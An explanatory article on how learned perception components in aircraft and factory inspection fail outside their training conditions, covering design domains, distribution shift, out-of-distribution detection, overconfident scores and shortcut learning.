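# How machine learning fails outside its training conditions in aerospace and automated manufacturing, and how engineers guard against it

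## Where learned components are used, and what makes a system safety-critical

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it, in slides hosted by the UN civil aviation body ICAO, as "algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data". Aircraft makers, drone companies and factories use it mainly for perception tasks such as recognising a runway, another aircraft or a scratch, where hand-written rules work poorly. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from such rules. It may perform well in conditions like those of its training examples but give wrong answers, without warning, when the light, weather, camera or product changes. How much harm those errors cause depends on the system around the component, so the subject belongs to safety engineering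 as much as to computer science.

### Rules and examples

An aircraft on approach might have a camera in its nose and software that must mark the corners of the runway in every frame. A programmer working by hand might write rules to find long straight edges, keep the pairs that converge towards the horizon, and discard any pair whose spacing does not fit a runway 45 metres wide at the aircraft's current height and distance. Each rule takes a few lines of code, which another engineer can read, dispute and test. The program will probably go wrong when the runway is covered in snow or has a road running parallel to it, and then the programmer adds more rules.

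The learned version starts from pictures. Engineers collect thousands of approach images and attach to each one the correct corner positions, its label. The component is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with a simple non-linear step between the layers, and its output depends on adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that may run into the millions. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output on image $x$ with parameters $\theta$. Training is a search for values of $\theta$ that make the average error over $n$ labelled examples small:

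$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ measures how far the output lies from that label. No term in the formula refers to runways, so the network learns about them only from the images. It can learn any regularity in the images that lowers the average, whether or not a pilot would recognise it. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a case from Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds vision systems for aircraft. A network for detecting aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has much the same triangular shape as a cone. Reviewers could not have removed this error from the code, because no line equated triangles with helicopters.

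In a factory, the camera might hang over a conveyor and photograph machined metal parts. For decades, factories have used hand-written software to measure drilled holes and compare them with the tolerance. Scratches and pores are harder to detect this way because they have no fixed shape and a smear of oil can look like either. So engineers train a neural network on pictures that inspectors have sorted into good and defective. If defects are too rare to collect, they may train it only on pictures of good parts and have it flag any part that looks different. The network typically outputs a score, and an engineer picks the threshold at which the station rejects a part. A stricter threshold catches more defects but also scraps more good parts.

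In nearly all the aviation projects described here, learning stops before the component enters service. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri in an interview that the company trains the algorithm on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one, then locks it and loads it into the avionics. Running the locked network on new inputs is called inference. At an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace presented it as an advantage that the same input gives the same output every time. This repeatability helps with testing, but a camera in flight hardly ever delivers the same frame twice, and repeatable output on old frames doesn't show that the output on a new one will be correct.

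### Present use

Much of the aviation work is still research. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists visual landing guidance, runway detection, the spotting of debris on runways and decision support for air traffic management. The paper itself studies the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that is not a learned component, because engineers computed it without training examples. They used dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes to the best action in each situation. But the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes, so researchers have trained neural networks, which are learned components, to reproduce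 the table in less space.

Other systems have reached test flights and demonstrations. Dassault Aviation has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter with a version planned for the 2030s in mind, according to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026). Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, uses machine learning in its autonomy software only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Joby engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the panel Evans covered that the rest of the software uses classical methods. He also said that a Joby aircraft had stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway without pilot input.

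Small drones have gone further, largely because most of them need no aircraft-style type certificate. Camera drones that use trained networks to avoid obstacles and follow a subject have been on sale since 2018, when the American company Skydio released its first model. Flying beyond the operator's sight is harder because the drone must detect other aircraft. Jon Damush of uAvionix said on the same panel that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 air-to-air encounters to train an optical system to do this.

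Certified civil aircraft use very few learned components. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* (late 2025) reports that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of gliders, birds and parachutes and backs up the existing traffic displays. A sponsored article, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), gave the end of 2025 as the expected approval date. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because in September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described cockpit AI as being at the demonstration stage, and EASA had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed rules.

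Collins Aerospace has got furthest with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by choosing a modest task. Its compact network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot may ignore. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the company and the FAA agreed in writing on the evidence that would show compliance. (Cofer works for Collins.) A safety function is one that is meant to keep a machine safe and whose failure immediately raises the risk of harm, so advice about altitude does not qualify. In certified airliners, the flight controls, engine controls and collision avoidance run on conventional software and computed tables. On the public record, machine learning performs almost none of these airliners' safety functions, and possibly none.

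Automation is far more widespread than machine learning, and news reports tend to confuse the two. *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft after its pilot becomes incapacitated, is now on more than 2,500 aircraft of 15 models. It navigates using satellite positioning and stored terrain and runway data. Its success as an automated system is not evidence of how a trained network would behave over an unfamiliar airport.

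In ordinary factory production, by contrast, a manufacturer needs no regulator's permission to let a camera reject a door panel. Cognex, a large maker of industrial cameras, has sold deep-learning inspection software since it bought the Swiss company ViDi Systems in 2017, and BMW has used trained image recognition in series production since about 2018. Neural networks also guide robots that pick loose parts out of bins, and predict when a bearing will need replacing. Most of this is quality work, and the functions that protect workers, such as stopping a robot when somebody opens the gate of its cell, remain almost entirely conventional. Quality inspection can still affect safety outside the factory, because a cracked turbine disc that passes inspection may later fail in an engine.

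### Hazard, risk and how rare a failure must be

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a swinging robot arm or an aircraft descending towards high ground. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs, so a severe hazard may carry a small risk if people are almost never exposed to it. A failure is an event after which an item no longer works as intended, whether it gives no output or a wrong one.

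Aviation guidance distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design, operation or maintenance. A sensor that corrodes has failed. A program with a bug contains an error from the start, even though it runs exactly as written. A learned component that marks a taxiway as a runway resembles the program with the bug, because its answer is wrong even though the hardware works. Engineers commonly call this a failure too, since the component did not perform its function, but statistics on how fast electronics wear out do not help predict it.

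A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people. This depends on how the system is used, so the same network can be safety-critical in one application and not in another. A network that outlines the runway on a screen is a convenience when the pilot compares the outline with the view through the windscreen. It becomes safety-critical if its output feeds the autopilot in fog, because a wrong answer can then destroy the aircraft.

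For large aeroplanes, regulators grade each failure condition by its worst credible effect and limit how probable a failure of each grade may be. The grade also normally determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developer must work.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 ("extremely improbable") | A |
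| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | no target | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough arithmetic. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so the chance of it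 ever having one particular catastrophic failure at the permitted rate is about 9%. No test programme can observe such a rate directly. The rules also forbid any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Software does not wear out, so it is not assigned a failure rate. Regulators accept disciplined development instead. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

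Machinery standards grade the protective function. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, and the parallel standard IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function fails dangerously in an hour of operation.

| PL | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
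| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 3 |

The designer finds the required performance level by asking how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape require level e. Even at level e, the permitted failure rate is ten to a hundred times higher than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. This is reasonable because a factory accident typically injures one person, while an airliner carries hundreds. As in aviation, the rates apply to hardware, and the standards control software through rules for its development.

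### From requirements to lines of code

Those rules assume that people wrote the software. Under DO-178C, the developer breaks a system requirement into high-level software requirements, breaks these into low-level ones, and writes code for each. The developer also links requirements and code in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement should not be there. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for learned components, contrasts this practice with machine learning, where training produces the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to a functional need.

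In the runway example, the chain breaks early. "Mark the runway corners to within two pixels" is a good requirement, but the next step down would have to state which patterns of brightness count as a corner. Engineers turned to training because they could not write that. A reviewer also cannot pick one of the model's several million weights and say what it is for. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, adds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

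Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, is affected most. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. The measure is useful because the tests are written from the requirements. If a program contains a branch for heights below 50 feet and no test enters it, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be in the program.

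For each unit in a layer, the code that runs a neural network multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Processing one picture repeats this loop many thousands of times, with some totals negative and others positive, so a single test can execute every statement and take the one decision both ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can yield 100% coverage. The figure would still be 100% if the weights were replaced with a set trained to recognise cats. Coverage is a sound check on the loop, where a programmer may well have made a mistake, but it doesn't test the weights, which determine the behaviour that matters.

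EASA will initially accept no learned component that includes items at level A or B, and the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE likewise covers nothing more critical than level C. Neither therefore currently provides a route to approval for machine learning in functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

### Stopping

Most factory machines can be made safe by stopping them, an advantage that no assurance level can provide. A robot that halts when a scanner detects a person, or when its own vision system returns nonsense, reaches a safe state within moments, though production is lost. Cutting the power at once may let a heavy part drop from a vacuum gripper, so some machines brake under control before removing the power. Because a safe state is so easy to reach, a protective system can be simple, and it is acceptable for it to stop the machine unnecessarily fairly often.

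An aircraft has that option only on the ground. Joby's aircraft could stop for an object on the taxiway. During take-off, the crew can brake up to a calculated decision speed, but beyond it they must normally fly, even if an engine has failed. In the air, if a doubtful component is switched off, something else must do its task. If a pilot rejects the output of a camera-based runway finder on final approach, the aircraft has to climb away, use more fuel and return using another means of finding the runway, which must already be on board and working. Multicopter drones are an intermediate case because they can hover or land where they are, as long as the battery lasts and nobody is underneath.

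## Three boundaries: the design domain, the training data and what the model gets right

Before a system can reject a doubtful output, engineers have to decide what makes it doubtful. An input can lie outside the operational design domain, the training distribution or the model scope, and it can be inside one of these boundaries but outside another. A camera-based runway finder might fail in fog because it wasn't designed for fog, which is outside its operational design domain. It might fail in clear air over red desert because all its training images showed green fields, so the desert is outside its training distribution. It might also misplace a runway corner on an image very like thousands in its training set, in which case the image is outside the model scope.

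### What each boundary contains

The operational design domain (ODD) states the operating conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. SAE International introduced the term in the car industry to describe the roads, weather and times of day for which an automated driving system is meant. EASA applies it to the learned component alone and calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. The two need different levels of detail. "Daylight" may be enough to describe the aircraft's conditions, but the network's developers need a range of image brightness. EASA expects the ODD to give a range and a distribution for each parameter, and any dependence between parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to write an ODD, and proposes a standard table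 format.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are assumed to come from. Engineers treat their images as random draws from a much larger supply in which some kinds of image are common and others rare. Unlike the ODD, this distribution is not written down, and developers have only the examples drawn from it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the training distribution.

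The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct or accurate enough. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it for a model $f$ as

$$D_f=\{x\in X \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$. The scope belongs to one particular model. If engineers retrain the network and get different weights, the scope will probably change, even though the ODD and the images stay the same.

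What the model gets right also depends on how much error the engineers tolerate. A runway detector usually draws a box around the runway, and a common score is the area that box shares with the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left scores 0.67. That counts as correct under the usual threshold of 0.5 but wrong under a stricter threshold of 0.7.

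### Two maps of the same ground

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts dangerous inputs by these boundaries. An ODD violation is an input outside the stated conditions. An OOD threat is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. An in-distribution error is an input from the training distribution that the model gets wrong. The scheme places the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend that developers define the domain first and then collect data to fit it, though real datasets sometimes include data from outside the ODD. The table shows some possible combinations for a runway finder designed for daylight.

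| Input | Inside the ODD | From the training distribution | In the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approach over farmland, corners correct | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear approach over farmland, one corner on a taxiway | yes | yes | no |
| Clear approach over desert absent from training, corners correct | yes | no | yes |
| The same desert approach, corners wrong | yes | no | no |
| Dusk approach, with dusk images left in the training set by mistake, corners correct | no | yes | yes |
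| Fog, no runway found | no | no | no |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws similar boundaries. W is everything the system could meet in the world, C is the ODD within W, and M is the part of the ODD that the model covers. B marks gaps in M caused by the training process or the model's structure. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C, while a rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. A sign falls in B if the model failed to learn it because engineers tuned the model for the best overall score.

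The regions in Hodge and colleagues' map match those of Dario and colleagues fairly well, but the labels differ. Hodge and colleagues also call B out-of-distribution (OOD), so what Dario and colleagues class as an in-distribution error is an OOD input on their map. Their map points to causes, since missing data leaves gaps around M and poor training leaves holes in it. However, it has no region for a correct answer on an unfamiliar input, such as the desert approach in the table. Dario and colleagues' scheme is more useful here because it treats where an input comes from and whether the model gets it right as separate questions.

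### The landing cone

The best public example of a written ODD in aviation comes with LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset from Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023). It has 14,433 training images of 32 runways, all rendered with Google Earth Studio, a tool that makes films from satellite imagery. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings.

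They began by defining a "generic landing approach cone", the set of positions and attitudes an aircraft might have on a normal landing. Positions are measured from the aiming point, a mark about 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
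| Lateral path angle | up to 4° either side of the centreline |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway heading) | up to 10° either way |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8° down to level |
| Roll (bank) | up to 10° either way |

Two nautical miles out, an aircraft inside the cone is between about 140 and 250 metres above the runway and within about 260 metres of the centreline. The runway must also have the striped threshold marking that pilots call the piano, and the whole runway must be visible. The aircraft must be in the cone of only one runway, and the approach must take place in daylight, without cloud, rain or other bad weather.

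Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain where these conditions came from. They started with the cone, then added the single-runway rule because a detector without further help can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft is meant to land on. They added clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Part of the boundary therefore reflects the limits of the image software rather than where aircraft need to land. This is acceptable in a research dataset, but for a product, Cappi and colleagues would send such restrictions back to the designers of the whole system, who may have to change either the operating conditions or the architecture. The single-runway rule alone is severe, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic, according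 to Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*.

Even a dataset built around a definition may not fit it. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 LARD training images they used against the cone, and only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside. They could not check weather or lighting because the image records did not include them. Much of the mismatch probably comes from how the generator picks positions. It starts at the centre of each range and adds noise from a bell curve, whose tails can extend past the limits. The chance that an image breaks at least one limit also grows with the number of parameters. An image with an independent 93% chance of meeting each of six ranges has only a 65% chance of meeting them all. Dario and colleagues removed the out-of-domain images before training their own model.

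The cone also leaves out some ordinary landings. An airliner approaching at 140 knots in a 25-knot crosswind has to point just over 10 degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline, which is outside the yaw range. Video from commercial flights may therefore fall outside the cone on a windy day, although Ducoffe and colleagues assumed it lies inside. In the revised version, Bougacha and colleagues allow 24 degrees of yaw far from the runway and 18.5 degrees close to it.

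They also labelled a band just outside the new domain, where a parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. A model trained to detect only in-domain runways still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band, or 57%. A second model, whose training targets included the band, found 7,808. Performance therefore does not collapse at the edge of the ODD. The designers commit to the model's performance only inside the ODD, but the model may work outside it or fail well inside it.

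### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Conditions can also change after training. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its right answer. The probability of meeting the pair is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ describes how common each image is and $p(y\mid x)$ describes which answers are right for it. Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs of each kind occur, with the right answer for each input unchanged:

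$$p_{\text{op}}(x)\neq p_{\text{train}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{op}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

Here "op" stands for operation. A runway finder trained on summer images undergoes covariate shift when the aircraft starts flying under a low winter sun. The same happens to an inspection station when the factory fits brighter lamps, because the images change but a scratched part is still scratched. Bougacha and colleagues deliberately produced such a shift by rendering the same approaches with five image sources. A model trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources.

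A model that was right about every possible image would be immune to covariate shift. Real models make more errors on some kinds of image than on others, and the shift changes the mix. If $e(x)$ is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, its error rate is

$$R=\int p(x)\,e(x)\,dx$$

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of midday images and 20% of dusk images, and that dusk images make up 5% of the training distribution. The expected error rate is about 2%. If half the flights in winter arrive at dusk, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the network has not changed and its training data included both kinds of image. A detector that examines images one at a time might flag none of them.

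Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs contain, such as a kind of object or defect absent from training. In the simplest case, an answer that had zero probability in training becomes possible:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y)=0,\qquad p_{\text{op}}(y)>0$$

A traffic detector trained to distinguish aeroplanes from helicopters may encounter a delivery drone. A foundry may change its pouring temperature and begin to produce cold shuts (seams where two streams of metal met without fusing), a defect absent from its inspection network's training images. A network whose only labels are "scratch", "pore" and "good" cannot classify a cold shut correctly. One that only sorts parts into "good" and "defective" may still reject the part, so semantic shift does not always take an input outside the model scope.

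Hodge and colleagues divide semantic shift further. In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. This can matter even when no new class appears. Suppose a faint dark spot shows on half of all porous parts and on 1% of sound ones. When one part in a hundred is porous, a spotted part has about a 34% chance of being porous. If a bad batch of metal raises the proportion to one in ten, the chance rises to about 85%, so the same picture should be classified differently. In concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same while $p(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, when a customer halves the permitted scratch length, some parts that were good become defective. Similarly, an airport may close a runway that still looks the same from the air.

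### Faults, attacks and drift

Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults, such as a blurred camera or a vibrating mount, among the causes of covariate shift. These faults do change the pixels, but it helps to keep them separate from the shift because a technician can repair a broken camera, whereas a change such as low winter sun involves no hardware failure. A fault may also violate the definition of covariate shift, which requires $p(y\mid x)$ to stay the same. If blur erases a fine scratch, the image of a scratched part becomes identical to that of a good one, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes, and retraining cannot recover the lost detail.

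Bad data can also pass every range check. EASA calls a value an inlier if it falls inside the ODD only because of a data-handling error, such as a confusion of units. A temperature of 30 degrees Fahrenheit is just below freezing, but software that reads it as Celsius will treat it as warm.

An attacker creates an adversarial input by searching for a small change to an input that produces a large change in the output. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there. Guérin and colleagues classify such inputs as OOD and distinguish them from covariate shift by the malicious intent, while Dario and colleagues count them as in-distribution errors. The disagreement is understandable, because the altered image may look the same as the original to a person. The attacker is looking for the edge of the model scope, regardless of how common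 the resulting image is in the training distribution. Defending against this also requires security measures, because an attacker, unlike the weather, can adapt to a defence.

Slow drift is any gradual change, whether covariate shift or semantic shift. A lamp that loses 1% of its brightness each month causes covariate shift, because it is about 11% dimmer after a year even though no day's pictures look different from those of the day before. A cutting tool that slowly wears until it leaves a new kind of burr causes semantic shift. Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that suits drift, in which a whole set of images counts as OOD once the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. To measure that accuracy, someone must keep checking a sample of recent images by hand.

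### Hard cases

If a crew repaints a runway that appears in the training set, an approach to it under a clear sky is still inside the ODD as long as the piano markings are there. It is harder to tell whether the new image comes from the training distribution, because fresh paint is unusual for this runway but may be common across the whole set. Tyre marks may matter more than the paint. Cappi and colleagues identify them as a clue that people use, perhaps unconsciously, to spot runways, but require a model to work without them because not all runways have heavy tyre marks. Repainting can also make test results wrong. Bougacha and colleagues found that repainted markings can sit several metres or more from the coordinates in a public runway database, so a correct detection may be scored as an error until someone updates the record.

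If a defect appears in two of 10,000 training pictures, a third example is by definition in-distribution, though rare, so missing it is an in-distribution error. Hodge and colleagues would place the missed example outside M, as they do their rare traffic sign. EASA's term is edge case, meaning a situation that is rare on one parameter of the ODD. Training does little to make the network detect such a defect, because missing both pictures lowers accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Two examples are also too few to estimate precisely how common the defect is. The usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number per 10,000 parts runs from about 0.2 to 7.

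Some inputs, which EASA calls novelties, satisfy the written ODD only because the engineers who wrote it forgot a parameter. For example, if a solar farm beside the runway dazzles the camera on a clear day, the approach still meets every LARD condition, because none of them covers glare. Until the engineers add a condition for glare, a check of the stated conditions will accept the image.

Errors on ordinary images are the easiest case to categorize, but they are the most awkward for safety. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier on the 50,000 images it was trained on, the most familiar inputs it could have, and it got 127 of them wrong.

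### Is it enough to reject unfamiliar inputs?

Much research on runtime monitors, mechanisms that watch a component in operation and reject inputs or outputs they judge unsafe, concentrates on detecting OOD inputs. The case for relying on this alone needs three premises:

1. The model is right on inputs that come from the training distribution.
2. A detector can identify every input that does not.
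3. The system rejects those inputs, and something safe takes over.

If all three premises held, no wrong output would cause harm. One of them, that something safe can take over, depends on the machine. Guérin and colleagues dispute the other two.

One paper argues that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has no clear target. When a set of test photographs was brightened in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. The definition of OOD doesn't specify at which step the photographs left the training distribution. A researcher has to choose the step, and a detector that looks excellent with one choice may look poor with another.

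They then accepted the premise anyway and simulated a perfect detector, which was possible because they knew which images they had taken from elsewhere or altered. They tested it in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 sets of OOD images with two network designs. The sets contained new kinds of object, images with changed brightness, blur or resolution, and adversarial attacks. Even with new kinds of object, where the detector should do best, it typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed a larger share in the scenarios with changed images or adversarial attacks. All the errors it missed were on in-distribution images, which contradicts the claim that the model is right on familiar inputs.

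The 7% figure probably makes the detector look better than it is, because the share of errors it misses depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. If a model is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 107 errors when the test has equal numbers of each. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which is closer to normal operation, it catches about one error in eight.

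These experiments used small photographs of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the percentages do not carry over to runways or castings, but the argument still applies because a single in-distribution error is enough to disprove the first premise. Dario and colleagues combined a landing-cone check with a simple OOD detector on LARD. Even then, 12.7% of test images produced an error that neither check caught, compared with 20.2% without monitoring.

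Even a perfect OOD detector rejects some correct outputs. It would reject the desert approach in the table that the model gets right, along with the one it gets wrong. Rejecting the correct output adds to the availability cost, the share of all inputs on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its output.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the model's errors and accepts its correct answers, wherever the inputs come from. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. This is the right target for safety, but it is not a method for building a monitor. The true edge of the model scope is unknown in operation, because finding it would require the right answer to every input, and a system with those answers would not need the model. Engineers can measure it only on labelled images, which come from conditions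 that somebody thought to collect. For conditions nobody foresaw, a warning that the input looks unfamiliar may be the only one available, so detecting OOD inputs is still worthwhile as one safeguard among several.

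## Why a learned component can be wrong and confident, and how the error spreads

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. Because of how networks compute this score, it often stays high even when the input is unfamiliar. This makes it an unreliable warning of a doubtful output, though it would be the easiest one to use. A confident wrong answer does more damage if it feeds a control loop or if several machines run the same network.

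### Confidence does not measure familiarity

The last layer of a classifier gives one number $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and engineers read the largest share as the confidence:

$$P_k=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A network that sorts castings into "good", "scratch" and "pore" might output 2, 1 and 0 for one image. Since $e^2\approx 7.39$, $e^1\approx 2.72$ and $e^0=1$, the top class gets 7.39 out of 11.11, or about 67%. If the network uses rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative totals with zero, and adds no constants (biases) to its totals, multiplying every pixel value by ten also multiplies every total in the first layer by ten. The negative totals still become zero, and the same happens in each later layer. The outputs are then 20, 10 and 0, and the confidence is about 99.995%, although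 the scaled image holds no more evidence about the casting than the original.

Real networks usually have biases, but they only delay the effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region it acts as a single linear formula, $f(x)=Vx+a$. As the number $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gap between the highest output and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so for some class $k$

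$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(\alpha x)}}=1$$

This holds for almost every $x$ as long as no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfident scores, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger.

A camera cannot produce pixels ten times brighter than white, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the same paper also reports experiments on them. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kinds. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, averaging 46% on noise. The confidence score is therefore some indication of whether an input is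 familiar, but how good an indication depends on the network and the kind of unfamiliar input.

Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, it stayed at 76%. A later remedy, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class whose predicted probability provably dominates far from the training data. Neither remedy helps much with images of a runway at dusk, which are unfamiliar but close in pixel values to images of a runway at noon.

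Networks that output positions have the same weakness. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for its error. On held-out LARD images, the standard deviations were nearly right, needing an increase of about 20%. But the network learned to predict them from its training images, and nothing in that training makes them large for kinds of images it didn't include. Valentin and colleagues therefore warn that the network may be highly confident and severely wrong on out-of-distribution inputs.

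### Features that happened to work

A network can also give a confident answer about an ordinary-looking image without finding any of the features that should support that answer, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out. A "shortcut" is an irrelevant clue that a network has learned to rely on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the idea to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face. Hans could not answer when the face was hidden. A network that relies on a shortcut also fails when the clue is missing, but an ordinary test set won't reveal this because the clue is usually present there too.

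In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested a simple detector for industrial inspection. It learned only from images of good products and scored each new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest good ones. Across five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, it missed 4% of the defective items. When the researchers replaced the routine that shrinks the camera image with a better one, which smooths out fine-grained noise, the detector missed 26%. Part of every item's score had come from noise in irrelevant parts of the image. Without that noise, all the scores dropped, and many defective items fell below the threshold for being flagged.

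Blurring the images before they reached the detector removed most of the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of such detectors more than the data, because a plain pixel distance cannot filter out noise.

After an earthquake or a storm, analysts use satellite images to decide which buildings are damaged. Damage comes in clusters, so a model trained on these images can learn the shortcut of judging a building by its neighbours. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how far nine models relied on this shortcut. They moved images of intact buildings, pixels unchanged, into damaged neighbourhoods. Excluding floods, where the official damage scale itself refers to the surroundings, the models classed 73–87% of the moved buildings as damaged. All nine also missed between a third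 and a half of the real damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

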